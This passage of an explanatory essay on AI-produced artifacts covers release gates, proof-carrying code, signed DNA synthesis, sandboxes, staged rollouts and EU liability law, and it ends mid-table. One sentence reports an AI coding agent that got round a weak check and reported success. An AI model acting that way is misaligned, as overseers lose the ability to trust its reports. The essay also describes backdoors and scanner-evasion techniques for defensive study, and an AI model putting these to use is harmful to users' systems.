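After 100 reports, the weighted average chance of a flood is about 0.34 percent. A cautious gate instead uses the highest chance of a flood given by any theory that is still plausible, say one with a weight of at least 1 percent. That bound is 2 percent. After 500 reports, the second theory is no longer plausible, and the bound falls to 0.1 percent. If one of the plausible theories is true, the real chance of a flood can't be higher than the bound.

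A probabilistic model represents what strangers will do better than a fixed set of behaviours does. It weights the possibility of a slow sensor in proportion to the evidence for it, and the gate can drop that possibility as evidence against it builds up. A verifier with a nondeterministic model would still require a proof that covers slow sensors, whether there had been 500 good reports or 5 million.

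*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops a related rule for an AI system that makes predictions. People specify the harmful event, which they can do in ordinary language, and the system allows for several interpretations. A guardrail withholds a prediction if giving it would raise the *log-odds* of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, by a threshold α or more compared with giving no prediction. The designers choose α conservatively because the probability estimates may be wrong.

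If a release gate used this rule with α at 0.5, it would judge three artifacts as follows:

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Increase in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.69 | withhold |
| 1% | 2% | 0.70 | withhold |
| 30% | 40% | 0.44 | release |

The rule depends mainly on ratios, so it is strict about rare disasters and lenient about harm that is already common. Allowing the last artifact looks wrong if the harm is serious, because it adds far more expected harm than the other two. A gate could also limit the absolute increase in probability.

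Comparing release with silence handles other people's choices well and lets an ordinary new compiler through, but it can miss small increases that add up. Suppose 20 successive releases each raise the log-odds of the same disaster by 0.4. Each passes on its own, but together they raise the log-odds by 8, which multiplies the odds by about 3,000 and turns a one-in-a-million chance into about 0.3 percent. To catch this, a gate would have to measure each release against a fixed starting point and know about other producers' releases.

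### What the probabilistic bound would need

The bound holds only if the theories the system considers include one close to the truth. All three theories about the pump library assume that floods happen at a steady rate. None of them includes a saboteur who waits until a thousand plants rely on the library, so no number of good reports would make the gate's forecast account for one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recommends a very expressive family of theories, with no limit on their length, which makes the family more likely to include the right one. But a theory detailed enough to describe an unusual person's plans is long, so it starts with very little weight, and a gate that ignores theories with less than 1 percent of the weight would ignore it.

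Computing the weights is also difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues note that exact Bayesian inference is usually intractable, but that neural networks can approximate it and the approximation improves as training continues. Ammann explains that guarantees that hold only in the limit are weak because, at any given moment, the estimate may have missed a whole group of possibilities. That kind of error is likely when the possibilities are uses that strangers might find for a tool.

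The pump firm would then have to turn a chance per plant into a chance per release, because the release gate decides once for everybody. With a 0.1 percent chance of a flood at each plant and 1,000 independent installations, the chance of at least one flood is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63 percent

To keep it below 1 percent, the chance at each plant would have to be about 1 in 100,000. A statistical rule of thumb is that if nothing has gone wrong in n independent trials, one can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. The pump firm would therefore need about 300,000 plants that had used the library without a flood.

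A simulated plant could supply many of those trials if the only question were how pumps behave. It can't show which sensors and tanks strangers have or what they want, because its designers would have to put that information in themselves. The producer of a narrow product with known customers, such as a controller for one model of tank, may know enough about them to make the bound useful on the day of release. For a library in a public registry, most of the evidence about its users comes from people who have already installed it.

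## Can the check be moved to the point of use?

Someone who installs the pump-control library can look at the sensor and measure the tank, which the pump firm can't do. A check at installation could use facts that are unavailable at release. But a dairy has neither the time nor the skill to analyse somebody else's code. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, found a way for the code's producer to do the hard part of the work.

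### Proof-carrying code

They started from a problem with operating systems. A program can run faster inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but a faulty program there can corrupt everything else on the machine. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that such a program should arrive with a proof of its safety. Their method, *proof-carrying code*, has four steps:

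1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. It lists what a program may do, under what conditions, and what the recipient promises will be true when the program starts.
2. The producer writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The recipient works out, from the program's machine code, the exact statement that must be true for the program to obey the policy. It then checks that the proof establishes this statement.
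4. If the proof holds, the recipient runs the program as often as it likes without checking again.

Because the recipient works out the statement itself, the producer can't pass off a valid proof of something else.

Necula and Lee give the example of a kernel that keeps a table of records, each with a tag and, 8 bytes further on, a data value. A user's program may read both parts of its own record, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. If the record starts at address r, the kernel promises:

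r and r + 8 are readable, and if the tag is not 0, r + 8 is writable

Their sample program adds 1 to the data when the tag allows it. From the program's instructions, the kernel works out what must be true for every r:

r + 8 and (r + 8) − 8 are readable, and if the tag is not 0, r + 8 is writable

The term (r + 8) − 8 appears because the program finds the tag by counting back from the data. The proof only has to add that (r + 8) − 8 equals r, which takes a small argument because numbers on a real processor wrap round when they get too large. The kernel checked the proof in 1.4 milliseconds, using a checker about five pages long. If the program changed the data without looking at the tag, the kernel would require a proof that r + 8 is always writable, which nobody could supply.

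A simpler scheme would be to run any program that carries a trusted author's signature. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, calls this weak, because trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. A proof is about the code, so it doesn't matter who wrote the program. If somebody alters the program in transit, the proof will almost always fail, and if it still holds, the altered program satisfies the policy. Ken Thompson's rigged compiler couldn't defeat the check either, because the proof covers the machine code that will run.

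The method also made programs faster. Necula and Lee tested it on four packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages an application receives. The kernel checked each filter once, which took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. After that, the filters ran about ten times as fast as filters that the kernel supervised step by step. After 1,200 messages, or about a second of traffic on the researchers' network, one filter had saved more time than its check had taken.

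Producing the proofs was the main obstacle. Necula and Lee used a theorem prover that they called a toy, and a programmer sometimes had to supply it with facts about arithmetic. The results with Lean suggest that AI agents have made proofs much easier to produce. The recipient still has to write a good policy.

### The dairy's own policy

Suppose the dairy's controller accepts only proof-carrying code, and its engineer has written this policy:

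- a sensor reading may be up to 30 seconds old;
- the pump raises the level by at most 0.5 cm a second;
- the rim is at 100 cm, and the level must never pass it.

The pump firm's original proof assumed a fresh reading every second. The controller works out a statement that allows 30 seconds between readings, finds that the proof doesn't establish it, and doesn't run the library. This prevents a spill, even though nobody at the pump firm has heard of the dairy.

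The firm can do better with a general proof. If d is the longest time between readings and R the height of the rim, the tank can't overflow as long as

target ≤ R − 0.5 × d

One file and one proof then serve every plant, and the dairy's limit of 85 cm no longer binds plants with faster sensors.

A sound release gate must establish that H(a, c) is false for every context in an open set. The dairy's check only has to establish that H(a, dairy) is false, and someone who works there can describe that context.

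That person can describe it wrongly. If the engineer copies "one reading per second" from a sales brochure, the proof still succeeds and the tank overflows. A policy can also leave out the property that matters. The dairy's policy doesn't cover the caustic fluid, so the controller would accept a library that meets the policy but fills the tank while somebody is inside cleaning it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on AI coding agents that wrote security software together with proofs. The proof tool confirmed 49,280 statements about the code, but faults remained. One encoder worked correctly for only one choice of settings, and in another case an agent got round a weak check and reported success.

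A producer may also not want to show the recipient its work. For this case, *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a method similar to proof-carrying code. An AI agent submits an action with a short cryptographic certificate that the action satisfies the recipient's policy. The recipient still has to write the policy, but can check the certificate without repeating the agent's computation and, if necessary, without seeing the private data behind it. A machine shop might learn that a bracket meets its load limit before receiving the drawing.

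### Machines that demand a proof

Proof-carrying code lets recipients protect themselves, but a saboteur who wants to flood a tank can write a policy that allows flooding, or run the library on a machine that doesn't check it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose building the check into the machine so that its owner can't skip it.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" defines a *provable contract* as a formal rule that secure hardware checks before a physical action. The rule can require a proof about a program, a valid signature or other cryptographic evidence. *Provably compliant hardware* is a machine that operates only under such a contract. Provable contracts generalise smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out a transaction when certain conditions hold. A second set of rules governs changes to the contracts, for example through a vote, because contracts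 will need amending when the equipment or the law changes.

Tegmark and Omohundro's main example is a bioterrorist attack. A group uses an advanced AI system to design a virus and the steps to make it, hires a laboratory to synthesise the DNA, spreads the virus over a city with drones, and uses AI accounts on social media to spread its message. In the world they propose, checks would stop the group at every stage. The design tool would not produce a virus without a proof that the virus was safe for humans. Chips in data centres would not run uncertified AI programs, and factories would not sell chips that lacked the checks. The synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, and the social media accounts would require proof that a human was behind them.

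One working refusal can be enough if it blocks a step the group can't do without. The group needs the DNA, but it could manage without drones or social media. The refusals may also fail together, as the two identical reference units on Ariane 5 did, if all the machines rely on the same secure chip and somebody finds a flaw in it.

Most of this hardware doesn't exist yet. Phones and laptops already contain protected areas that store cryptographic keys, and some devices erase their keys when they detect tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that a device would detect every physically possible attack, and list this as an open problem. They also see a drawback in self-erasing devices, since an attacker who can't make a synthesiser produce a pathogen may still be able to disable it by setting off its tamper sensors.

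The checking chip can itself contain a planted flaw. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which a hidden capacitor on a chip charges a little each time a rare instruction runs, until it opens a back door. Dalrymple and colleagues add that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. They still count a few narrow devices among the easier early targets, such as chips that work only in a permitted place and synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens.

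### Signed jobs for DNA synthesisers

Omohundro points out that anyone can buy a DNA synthesiser for a few thousand dollars, with no control over what it makes. He proposes that these machines make only sequences signed by an approved authority, such as a government database or a committee that oversees new research.

A digital signature works with two keys. The authority uses a secret key to compute a signature from the sequence, and the machine holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them:

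sign(secret key, sequence) = signature

check(public key, sequence, signature) = valid or invalid

If somebody changes one letter of the sequence, the check returns "invalid" and the machine doesn't start. Engineers would have to prove that the machine can't start any other way, and that opening it to replace the public key would destroy it.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a testing tool that about a million programmers use, criticises the wider proposal. He says that proving a synthesiser's DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. By his account, biologists can't yet identify about 40 percent of the RNA in the human body. He also argues that a world model only moves the problem, since somebody then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time listing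 particular threats and working out which are serious.

Omohundro agrees that nobody can reliably tell whether a sequence is harmful, so his rule requires only a signature. His disagreement with Hatfield-Dodds is partly about wording. The 2023 paper describes designs that are "provably safe for humans" and synthesisers that need "a proof of safety", and Hatfield-Dodds fairly objects to those phrases.

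A committee that had to sign every new sequence would need a large staff. If researchers ordered a million sequences a year, half of them new, and each new one took an hour to review, the work would occupy about 300 people full time (500,000 hours at 1,700 a year). These figures are invented, but any large number of new orders would push the committee towards automatic approval, which would have the same weaknesses as the screening software that DNA suppliers use. A laboratory might also join two fragments that the committee had approved separately.

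Hatfield-Dodds also objects to some researchers' hope of releasing AI-made tools instead of autonomous agents. He argues that somebody will soon put such a tool in a loop that asks it for the best action, written as robot commands. The tool is then an agent, and it can run without any gate its producer built. A contract in the robot would still apply, which is the best reason for putting the check there.

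### Sandboxes and limited permissions

People who can't get proofs or special hardware can still limit what an artifact may touch. A *sandbox* keeps a running program away from the rest of the machine. In one early form, software fault isolation, a tool inserts a check before each of the program's memory operations so that the program can't reach outside its own area of memory. This requires neither a proof nor the producer's cooperation, but the checks slow every run. In Necula and Lee's tests, filters with proofs ran about 25 percent faster than filters with inserted checks.

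Necula and Lee's more serious complaint was that this kind of sandbox protects only memory. In their kernel table example, it could confine a program to its own record but couldn't enforce the rule that the data may change only when the tag is not zero.

Permissions in use today can be much more specific, but they have the same weakness. The dairy can deny the pump-control library access to the network and to other files, so an intruder's altered version couldn't steal passwords. But the library needs permission to open the valve to fill tanks, and an altered version could use that permission to flood the floor. Sandboxes work best when the harmful action isn't one the artifact needs to perform.

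### The tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, a maliciously altered version of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached users of the code editor Cursor with a back door in it. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports that this version was available in Cursor's extension marketplace for about 11 hours. Cursor's *Security notice* says that Anthropic did not develop it and that it affected at most 5,000 users.

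Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* describes a block of code that someone added to the front of the extension's main file, leaving the rest looking normal. The block ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, before the user did anything. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the machine remotely, then tried about every 60 seconds to open a connection through which the attacker could come back. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or access keys. The back door remained after a restart and after the extension was removed.

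Limited permissions reduced the damage. The attacker could log in only if the machine's remote login service was running. Turning it on requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Mac and Windows machines. On Macs, the attacker's code also often skipped this step by mistake. Anyone who had already turned the service on was still exposed.

Even a perfect release check of the genuine extension at Anthropic would have protected none of these users, because they received a different file. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Microsoft, which analysed the code, confirmed with Anthropic that nobody had broken into Anthropic's systems. Microsoft also found no malicious copy in its own marketplace. It is disputed whether one appeared on Open VSX, another public marketplace. According to Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code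 di Cursor installa backdoor SSH*, Cursor has not explained how the attacker got in.

### Signatures, installation checks and waiting

A *signed provenance record* identifies who built a file and from which source code, and carries the builder's signature. If every copy of Cursor had required Anthropic's signature on the exact file, the altered version should have failed the check, because an attacker inside the marketplace would not have had Anthropic's secret key. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Help Net Security that checking the publisher's name did not help because the listing was the real one.

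SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* reports that in 2025 a developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a look-alike of an extension for the Solidity programming language. The fake copied the original's description and logo, and it ranked fourth in the marketplace's search results, while the original ranked eighth. The download counts did not give the fake away either, with 54,000 recorded for it and 61,000 for the original. A signature would have helped only if the developer already knew whose signature to expect, because an impostor can sign a fake with their own key.

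A signature also can't show that a file is sound. The pump firm could sign the library that flooded the dairy, and the signature would be valid.

Automatic installation checks examine the file or run it on an isolated machine and watch what it does. They could plausibly have caught the altered Claude Code extension, which planted its key the moment it loaded. Sharma says that a coding extension that does this "should be caught in seconds". The fake Solidity extension was harder to judge because it contained little more than instructions to fetch a script from a website. That script fetched others, and the stealing program arrived at the end of the chain, partly through an image file with code hidden in it. One link in the chain was based on a tool that detects virtual machines, which scanners use to run suspicious programs in isolation, so it may have been able to hide its harmful behavior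 during a check.

Users could also wait before installing updates. Cursor removed the altered extension after 11 hours, so an editor that installed only updates at least a day old would never have received it. But waiting delays urgent repairs, such as the fixes for PHP2Shell, and does very little about latent defects, which often last for years. It also relies on someone else to check the new version first.

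### Approval for a limited period

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving an approval an end date, after which the system stops unless it passes verification again. A shorter period also makes the proof easier, because it has to cover less of the future. They recommend watching during that period for signs that the world model is wrong, and disabling the system if any appear.

The point of use is a good place to find the new information that makes a renewal worthwhile. Suppose the dairy's controller has a 30-day approval, and at each renewal it reports the longest gap between sensor readings. If the ageing sensor now leaves gaps of up to 40 seconds, the formula gives a new limit of 100 − 20 = 80 cm. A producer can also have a newer AI model review the same code before each renewal.

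The best period is a compromise. Suppose somebody discovers a flaw at a random moment and the producer stops renewing. With 30-day approvals, a copy of the library keeps running for another 15 days on average, and with one-day approvals for half a day. But each renewal can fail for a dull reason, such as a broken internet connection. With 1,000 plants and one failure in 10,000 renewals:

30-day approvals: 1,000 × 12.2 / 10,000 = about 1 needless stop a year

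1-day approvals: 1,000 × 365 / 10,000 = about 37 needless stops a year

As with any enforced limit, each stop has to be harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a moving car, whose controller nobody can safely disable without a backup. Depending on renewals also creates a risk. If the pump firm goes bankrupt and nobody takes over the approvals, 1,000 plants stop filling their tanks in the same month.

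A user who has the file can often remove the end date from the code or set the computer's clock back. Dalrymple and colleagues mention chips with a built-in time limit, which would be harder to bypass.

### What each approach asks of the user

| Approach | What the downstream user needs | Artifacts it fits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code | a proof checker, a policy and correct facts about the site | programs for a machine the user understands | the policy omits the harm or misdescribes the site |
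| Provably compliant hardware | new machines that enforce the rules | DNA orders, designs for automated factories, AI programs | someone defeats the hardware or uses an older machine |
| Signed jobs | a machine that refuses unsigned jobs | DNA orders, files for 3D printers | the authority errs, its key leaks, or approved parts combine badly |
| Sandboxes and permissions | a decision about what the artifact may touch | software, including AI agents that read documents | the harm comes through a permitted action |
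| Signed provenance records | the producer's genuine public key | software, datasets, design files | the genuine file is flawed, or someone steals the key |
| Installation checks | a scanner or a trial run | software | the harmful part arrives later or stays quiet during the check |
| Time-limited approval | a machine that enforces the end date and can stop safely | software and chips in continuous use | renewal adds no new information, or the user removes the date |

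Checks at the point of use work least well for documents. If a maintenance manual gives 9 bar instead of 6, a technician reads the figure and acts on it, with no software in between that could block it. The manufacturer can sign the manual so that the technician can confirm nobody altered it, but a signature can't show that the figure was wrong from the start. The closest substitute for an enforced policy is a habit, such as comparing the manual with the rating plate on the pump. Datasets are somewhat easier, because a team can check the provenance record before training a model. After training, the data's influence is spread through the model's weights, and the record is no longer attached to it.

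Files that people have already copied are nearly as hard to control. A programmer who pastes the twenty lines of `fill_to` into another program leaves the proof, the signature and the end date behind. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, somebody leaked its weights within a week, and copies then spread over a file-sharing network. The producer can't impose new conditions on those copies. Only the machines that run them could block them, and the machines that people already own don't.

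### Partial adoption

These approaches protect only the users and machines that adopt them. How much that matters depends on whether the harm is an accident. Suppose 1,000 plants install the pump-control library, and 2 percent of them have sensors that are too slow. Without any checks, 20 plants flood. If 80 percent of plants check a proof against their own policy, and those with slow sensors are as likely to check as the rest, about 4 flood. Accidental harm falls roughly in proportion to adoption, so each additional plant that checks helps.

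Deliberate harm doesn't fall in the same way, because an attacker needs only one synthesiser that runs unsigned jobs, just as they need only one DNA supplier that doesn't screen. If 99 percent of synthesisers refused unsigned jobs, finding one that accepted them would be harder and more conspicuous, but the protection would remain weak until nearly every machine followed the rule, including the older ones that the American screening policy leaves out.

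Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want a global standard requiring all suppliers of sufficiently powerful hardware to make it refuse programs without a proof. They compare this with medicines, which a company can't sell until it has satisfied a regulator. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says it should be illegal to build AI with general human-level abilities without at least a quantitative bound on its risks. Governments could force the makers of new chips and synthesisers to comply, because there are few of them. Enforcing the standard at thousands of small plants would be harder, and a dairy that runs the library on an old controller with no proof checker would still flood.

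## What can be done once an artifact is in use?

If the pump firm hears about a flood at one dairy in time, it can prevent one at the next plant. Drug regulators have long learned from failures in this way. They require new drugs to pass trials, one of the strictest release checks in use, and then monitor each approved drug for as long as doctors prescribe it.

### What a trial leaves open

Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug in trials and none of them has a serious side effect. If the drug harmed 1 patient in 1,000, the chance of such a clean result would be

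0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 5 percent

A rate above 1 in 1,000 would therefore probably have shown up, but a lower rate could easily have been missed. This is the 3/n rule that the pump firm applied to its plants, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. It approximately solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If a million people then take the drug, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 serious cases, even though the trial found none.

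MDedge, a medical news service, reports that most of the trials on which American approvals rest enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. With 1,000 patients, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 333, or about 3,000 cases among a million users. It gives no limit for an effect that takes two years to appear.

The rule also works only if doctors can recognise a case. Suppose 1 patient in 100 would have a heart attack during the trial anyway, and the drug adds 1 in 1,000. Researchers should then expect 16.5 heart attacks among 1,500 patients on the drug and 15 among 1,500 on a placebo, a difference they can't tell from chance.

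### Safety events in 222 approved drugs

Nicholas Downing and co-authors measured how much came to light after approval. In a 2017 study in *JAMA*, they followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. The abstract, which PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* reproduces, counts 123 safety events:

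- 61 new boxed warnings, the most prominent warning on an American drug label;
- 59 safety communications, in which the FDA alerts doctors and patients to a risk;
- 3 withdrawals from the market.

These events affected 71 drugs, or 32 percent. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years, according to Fricker's report on the study for the news site ecancer. The FDA's review before approval had taken a median of 311 days.

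In 120 of the 123 events, the drug stayed on sale and the advice about using it changed. A boxed warning, for example, may tell doctors which patients should not take the drug, which can prevent harmful use while keeping the drug available. The study therefore doesn't show that the FDA was wrong to approve the 71 drugs.

Some warnings take much longer. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments first tested in rodents, cites an older study in which half of all new boxed warnings came more than seven years after a drug's introduction. Drugs approved on early evidence may need corrections sooner. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* examined 52 cancer drugs approved in this way from 2011 to 2020. The FDA took safety action on 36 of them (69 percent), after a median of 2.2 years. That share isn't comparable with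 Downing's 32 percent, because it includes ordinary additions to the label's list of warnings, which his study did not count.

### How far the comparison with medicines goes

Monitoring a drug reveals facts about the people who take it, such as their other illnesses, and monitoring the pump-control library could likewise reveal slow sensors.

But drugs mostly harm patients one at a time, so the first cases serve as a warning for everyone else. If a saboteur added a line that made `fill_to` ignore the sensor after a certain date, it would affect every plant on the same day. The rule of three also can't account for a saboteur who waits for more plants to install the library, because it treats the trial as a random sample of later use.

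Medicine also has better records. A drug has a named maker, and the doctors who prescribe it can report what happens. A library in a public registry may have no list of users, and an engineer who cleans up a flood may never tell the pump firm. There are also fewer new drugs to monitor. The FDA approved about 22 a year in the period Downing studied, while one firm's AI agents could release that many programs in a day.

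Software has a large advantage over other artifacts because a firm can put a program on 3,000 machines in an afternoon, watch them overnight and replace the program in the morning.

### A staged rollout in numbers

In a *staged rollout*, the producer gives a new version to a few users first and to more users only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose 100,000 plants run the pump library, and the firm sends a new version to 1,000 of them, chosen at random. After a week it extends the version to 10,000 plants, and after another week to all of them. The two trial weeks contain 7,000 + 70,000 = 77,000 plant-days of use. The table shows how four different flaws would fare, all with invented numbers:

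| Flaw | Chance that it shows during the two weeks | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Floods the 2 percent of plants with slow sensors on the first day | practically 100% | about 20 floods, where a release to everybody would have caused 2,000 |
| Floods any plant with a chance of one in a million a day | 7% | if missed, about 37 floods a year |
| Stops the pump when a counter overflows after 819 days | 0 | the first 1,000 plants stop a week before the next 9,000 |
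| Ignores the sensor from 1 March next year | 0 | all 100,000 plants are at risk on the same day |

The rollout would catch the flaw that no release check at the pump firm could find, because it puts the library into real plants. It would still cause twenty floods, but the firm could start with fewer plants. With 150 plants, the rollout would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one slow sensor, and the expected number of floods would be three.

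The rare flaw takes far more use to detect. By the rule of three, the firm would need 3 million plant-days, or 10,000 plants running for 300 days, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Few firms would hold back a new version that long, and a firm shouldn't if the version fixes a security hole that attackers are using.

Staging gives some protection even against the counter overflow if all plants run their pumps equally often, because the early plants reach the overflow first and the firm has a week to repair the others. Staging doesn't protect against the date flaw. Testers can look for that flaw by setting the clocks forward on a few spare machines, though this wouldn't reveal a trigger that depends on a secret value.

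These results depend on which customers go first. If the firm starts with its best customers, who all have modern sensors, it will see no floods and learn nothing about the dairy. Somebody also has to report the floods. If each flood has a one in ten chance of being reported, there is still a 12 percent chance that the firm hears about none of the first 20.

The library could automatically send the firm the longest gap between sensor readings. The firm would then see gaps of thirty seconds, perhaps before any tank overflowed. But the library would need network access, which a careful plant may deny for good reasons.

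In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers without releasing it in stages. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million machines. Many could no longer start normally, and people had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike then committed to releasing such updates in stages.

### What a producer can take back

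When monitoring finds a flaw, the producer's options depend on where the copies are.

| Artifact | What the producer can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the producer's own servers | replace it or switch it off for everybody | harm already done |
| Installed software | send an update, or let an approval lapse | machines that are offline and owners who refuse |
| Copied code | publish a warning | every program into which somebody pasted it |
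| Published document | correct or remove the original | saved copies, and readers who have already acted |
| Dataset | remove it from the archive | models that others have trained on it |
| Built object, such as the bracket | ask owners to return it or have it inspected | objects whose owners nobody can find |
| DNA | ask the laboratory to destroy it | material that has left the laboratory |

Even for installed software, an update does not reach every user. Suppose 90,000 of the 100,000 plants install updates automatically, and each month 5 percent of those still running the flawed version install the update. After a year, about 5,400 plants still run the flawed version. These plants may be worse off than before the update, because an attacker can compare the old and new files to find the flaw.

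Recalling physical goods depends on finding their owners. The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, which covers non-food consumer products, has strengthened recall procedures since 13 December 2024, according to Mondaq's *Navigating the Evolving Product Liability Landscape*.

A producer can use this ordering before release. Wrongly approving hosted software, which the producer can switch off in a minute, does much less harm than wrongly approving a strand of DNA. It makes sense to require more evidence for artifacts that nobody can take back, and to offer a new program as a hosted service before distributing copies.

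### Reporting duties in the European Union

European law now requires some producers to report what they learn. The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which includes most hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. They cover products already on the market, as Jones Day (2026), a law firm, explains. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines, which run from the moment a manufacturer becomes aware of a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or of a severe security incident:

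1. an early warning within 24 hours;
2. a full notification within 72 hours;
3. a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for an incident.

The report goes to a national response team, which shares it with teams in other countries where the product is sold.

According to TechTarget, routine bugs are excluded, as are vulnerabilities that the manufacturer fixed before anyone exploited them. The flood at the dairy would not qualify because it involved no attacker. A line of code that an intruder added to the library probably would qualify once the firm learned that somebody had used it.

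According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the duty to report lasts even after the manufacturer stops supporting the product, but it begins only when the manufacturer learns of a problem. A customer's complaint or a news story can start the 24-hour reporting period. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for flaws, so those that never look have less to report.

The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, and Article 73 requires reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such laws, lists both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026. But The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the sections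 on high-risk systems, including the rules for deciding what counts as high-risk, now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The monitoring duties therefore seem to cover few systems until then. Systems already on the market by those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

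The omnibus did not delay the duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models, including reporting (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

All these AI Act duties concern AI systems. The pump library is ordinary code, so Article 72 doesn't require anyone to monitor it, even though an AI agent wrote it. The Act comes closest to covering artifacts by requiring AI-generated text, images, sound and video to carry a machine-readable mark. Systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. A technician can learn from the mark that an AI system wrote the manual, which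 may be a reason to check the pressure figure, but the mark doesn't show whether the figure is right.

### Liability for defective products

Liability law can make somebody pay after an artifact causes damage. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software now counts as a product, including software that runs in the cloud.

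The recitals, the explanations that open the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), exclude information, "mere source code" and free open-source software supplied outside a business. The kinds of artifact therefore fare very differently:

| Artifact | Is it a product under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Pump-control program, supplied commercially | yes |
| The same program as bare source code | no |
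| File that drives a 3D printer or milling machine | yes |
| Drawing that a person has to read and follow | probably not, since it is information |
| DNA that a supplier has made and shipped | probably, as a physical good |
| Maintenance manual published on its own | no |
| Dataset | probably not, since it is information |

The result changes if the pump's maker supplies the manual with the pump, because courts must consider a product's instructions when they judge its safety. A manual that gives a pressure of 9 bar for a pump that can bear only 6 could make the pump itself defective.

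A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. They therefore count harm only in foreseeable contexts, whereas a sound release gate had to count harm in every context and so reject even a compiler. A slow sensor is plausibly foreseeable if one plant in 50 has one. A line in the manual about fast sensors might not protect the pump firm from liability, since under the recitals a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

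Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. Under Article 11 of the directive, they can't use this defence when the defect is due to software, updates or missing safety updates within their control, and they have control as long as they can supply updates. On its own, this rule would reward firms that give up the ability to send updates, and according to its recitals the directive doesn't oblige anybody to provide them. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to provide updates during a product's support period.

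A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was in its control. Better AI reviewers should make this harder to prove. A bug that Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed and Mythos 5.2 found is discoverable now, so a firm that kept control of the software may not be able to argue that reviewers could not have found the bug at release.

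Claims under the directive also expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 if an injury was slow to appear, and some vulnerabilities last longer than ten years. Only individuals can claim, and not for damage to property used exclusively for work. So the dairy couldn't recover the cost of its flooded floor, but a worker burned by the cleaning fluid could claim for the injury.

Each member state must also write the rules into its own law by 9 December 2026. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found in June that only Hungary had done so and that ten other states had published drafts. Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October that software and AI systems should count as products, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software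 Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). The Commission's final report is due in late 2027.

### Who answers for an artifact that an AI produced

An AI agent can't be liable, because the directive places liability on people and firms. A manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, has one designed or made, or sells one under their own name. A pump firm that had an agent write its library fits that definition as well as a firm that hired a programmer. The main cases come out as follows, assuming that the library counts as a product, that it is defective and that a worker is injured:

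| What happened | Who is liable under the directive |
|---|---|
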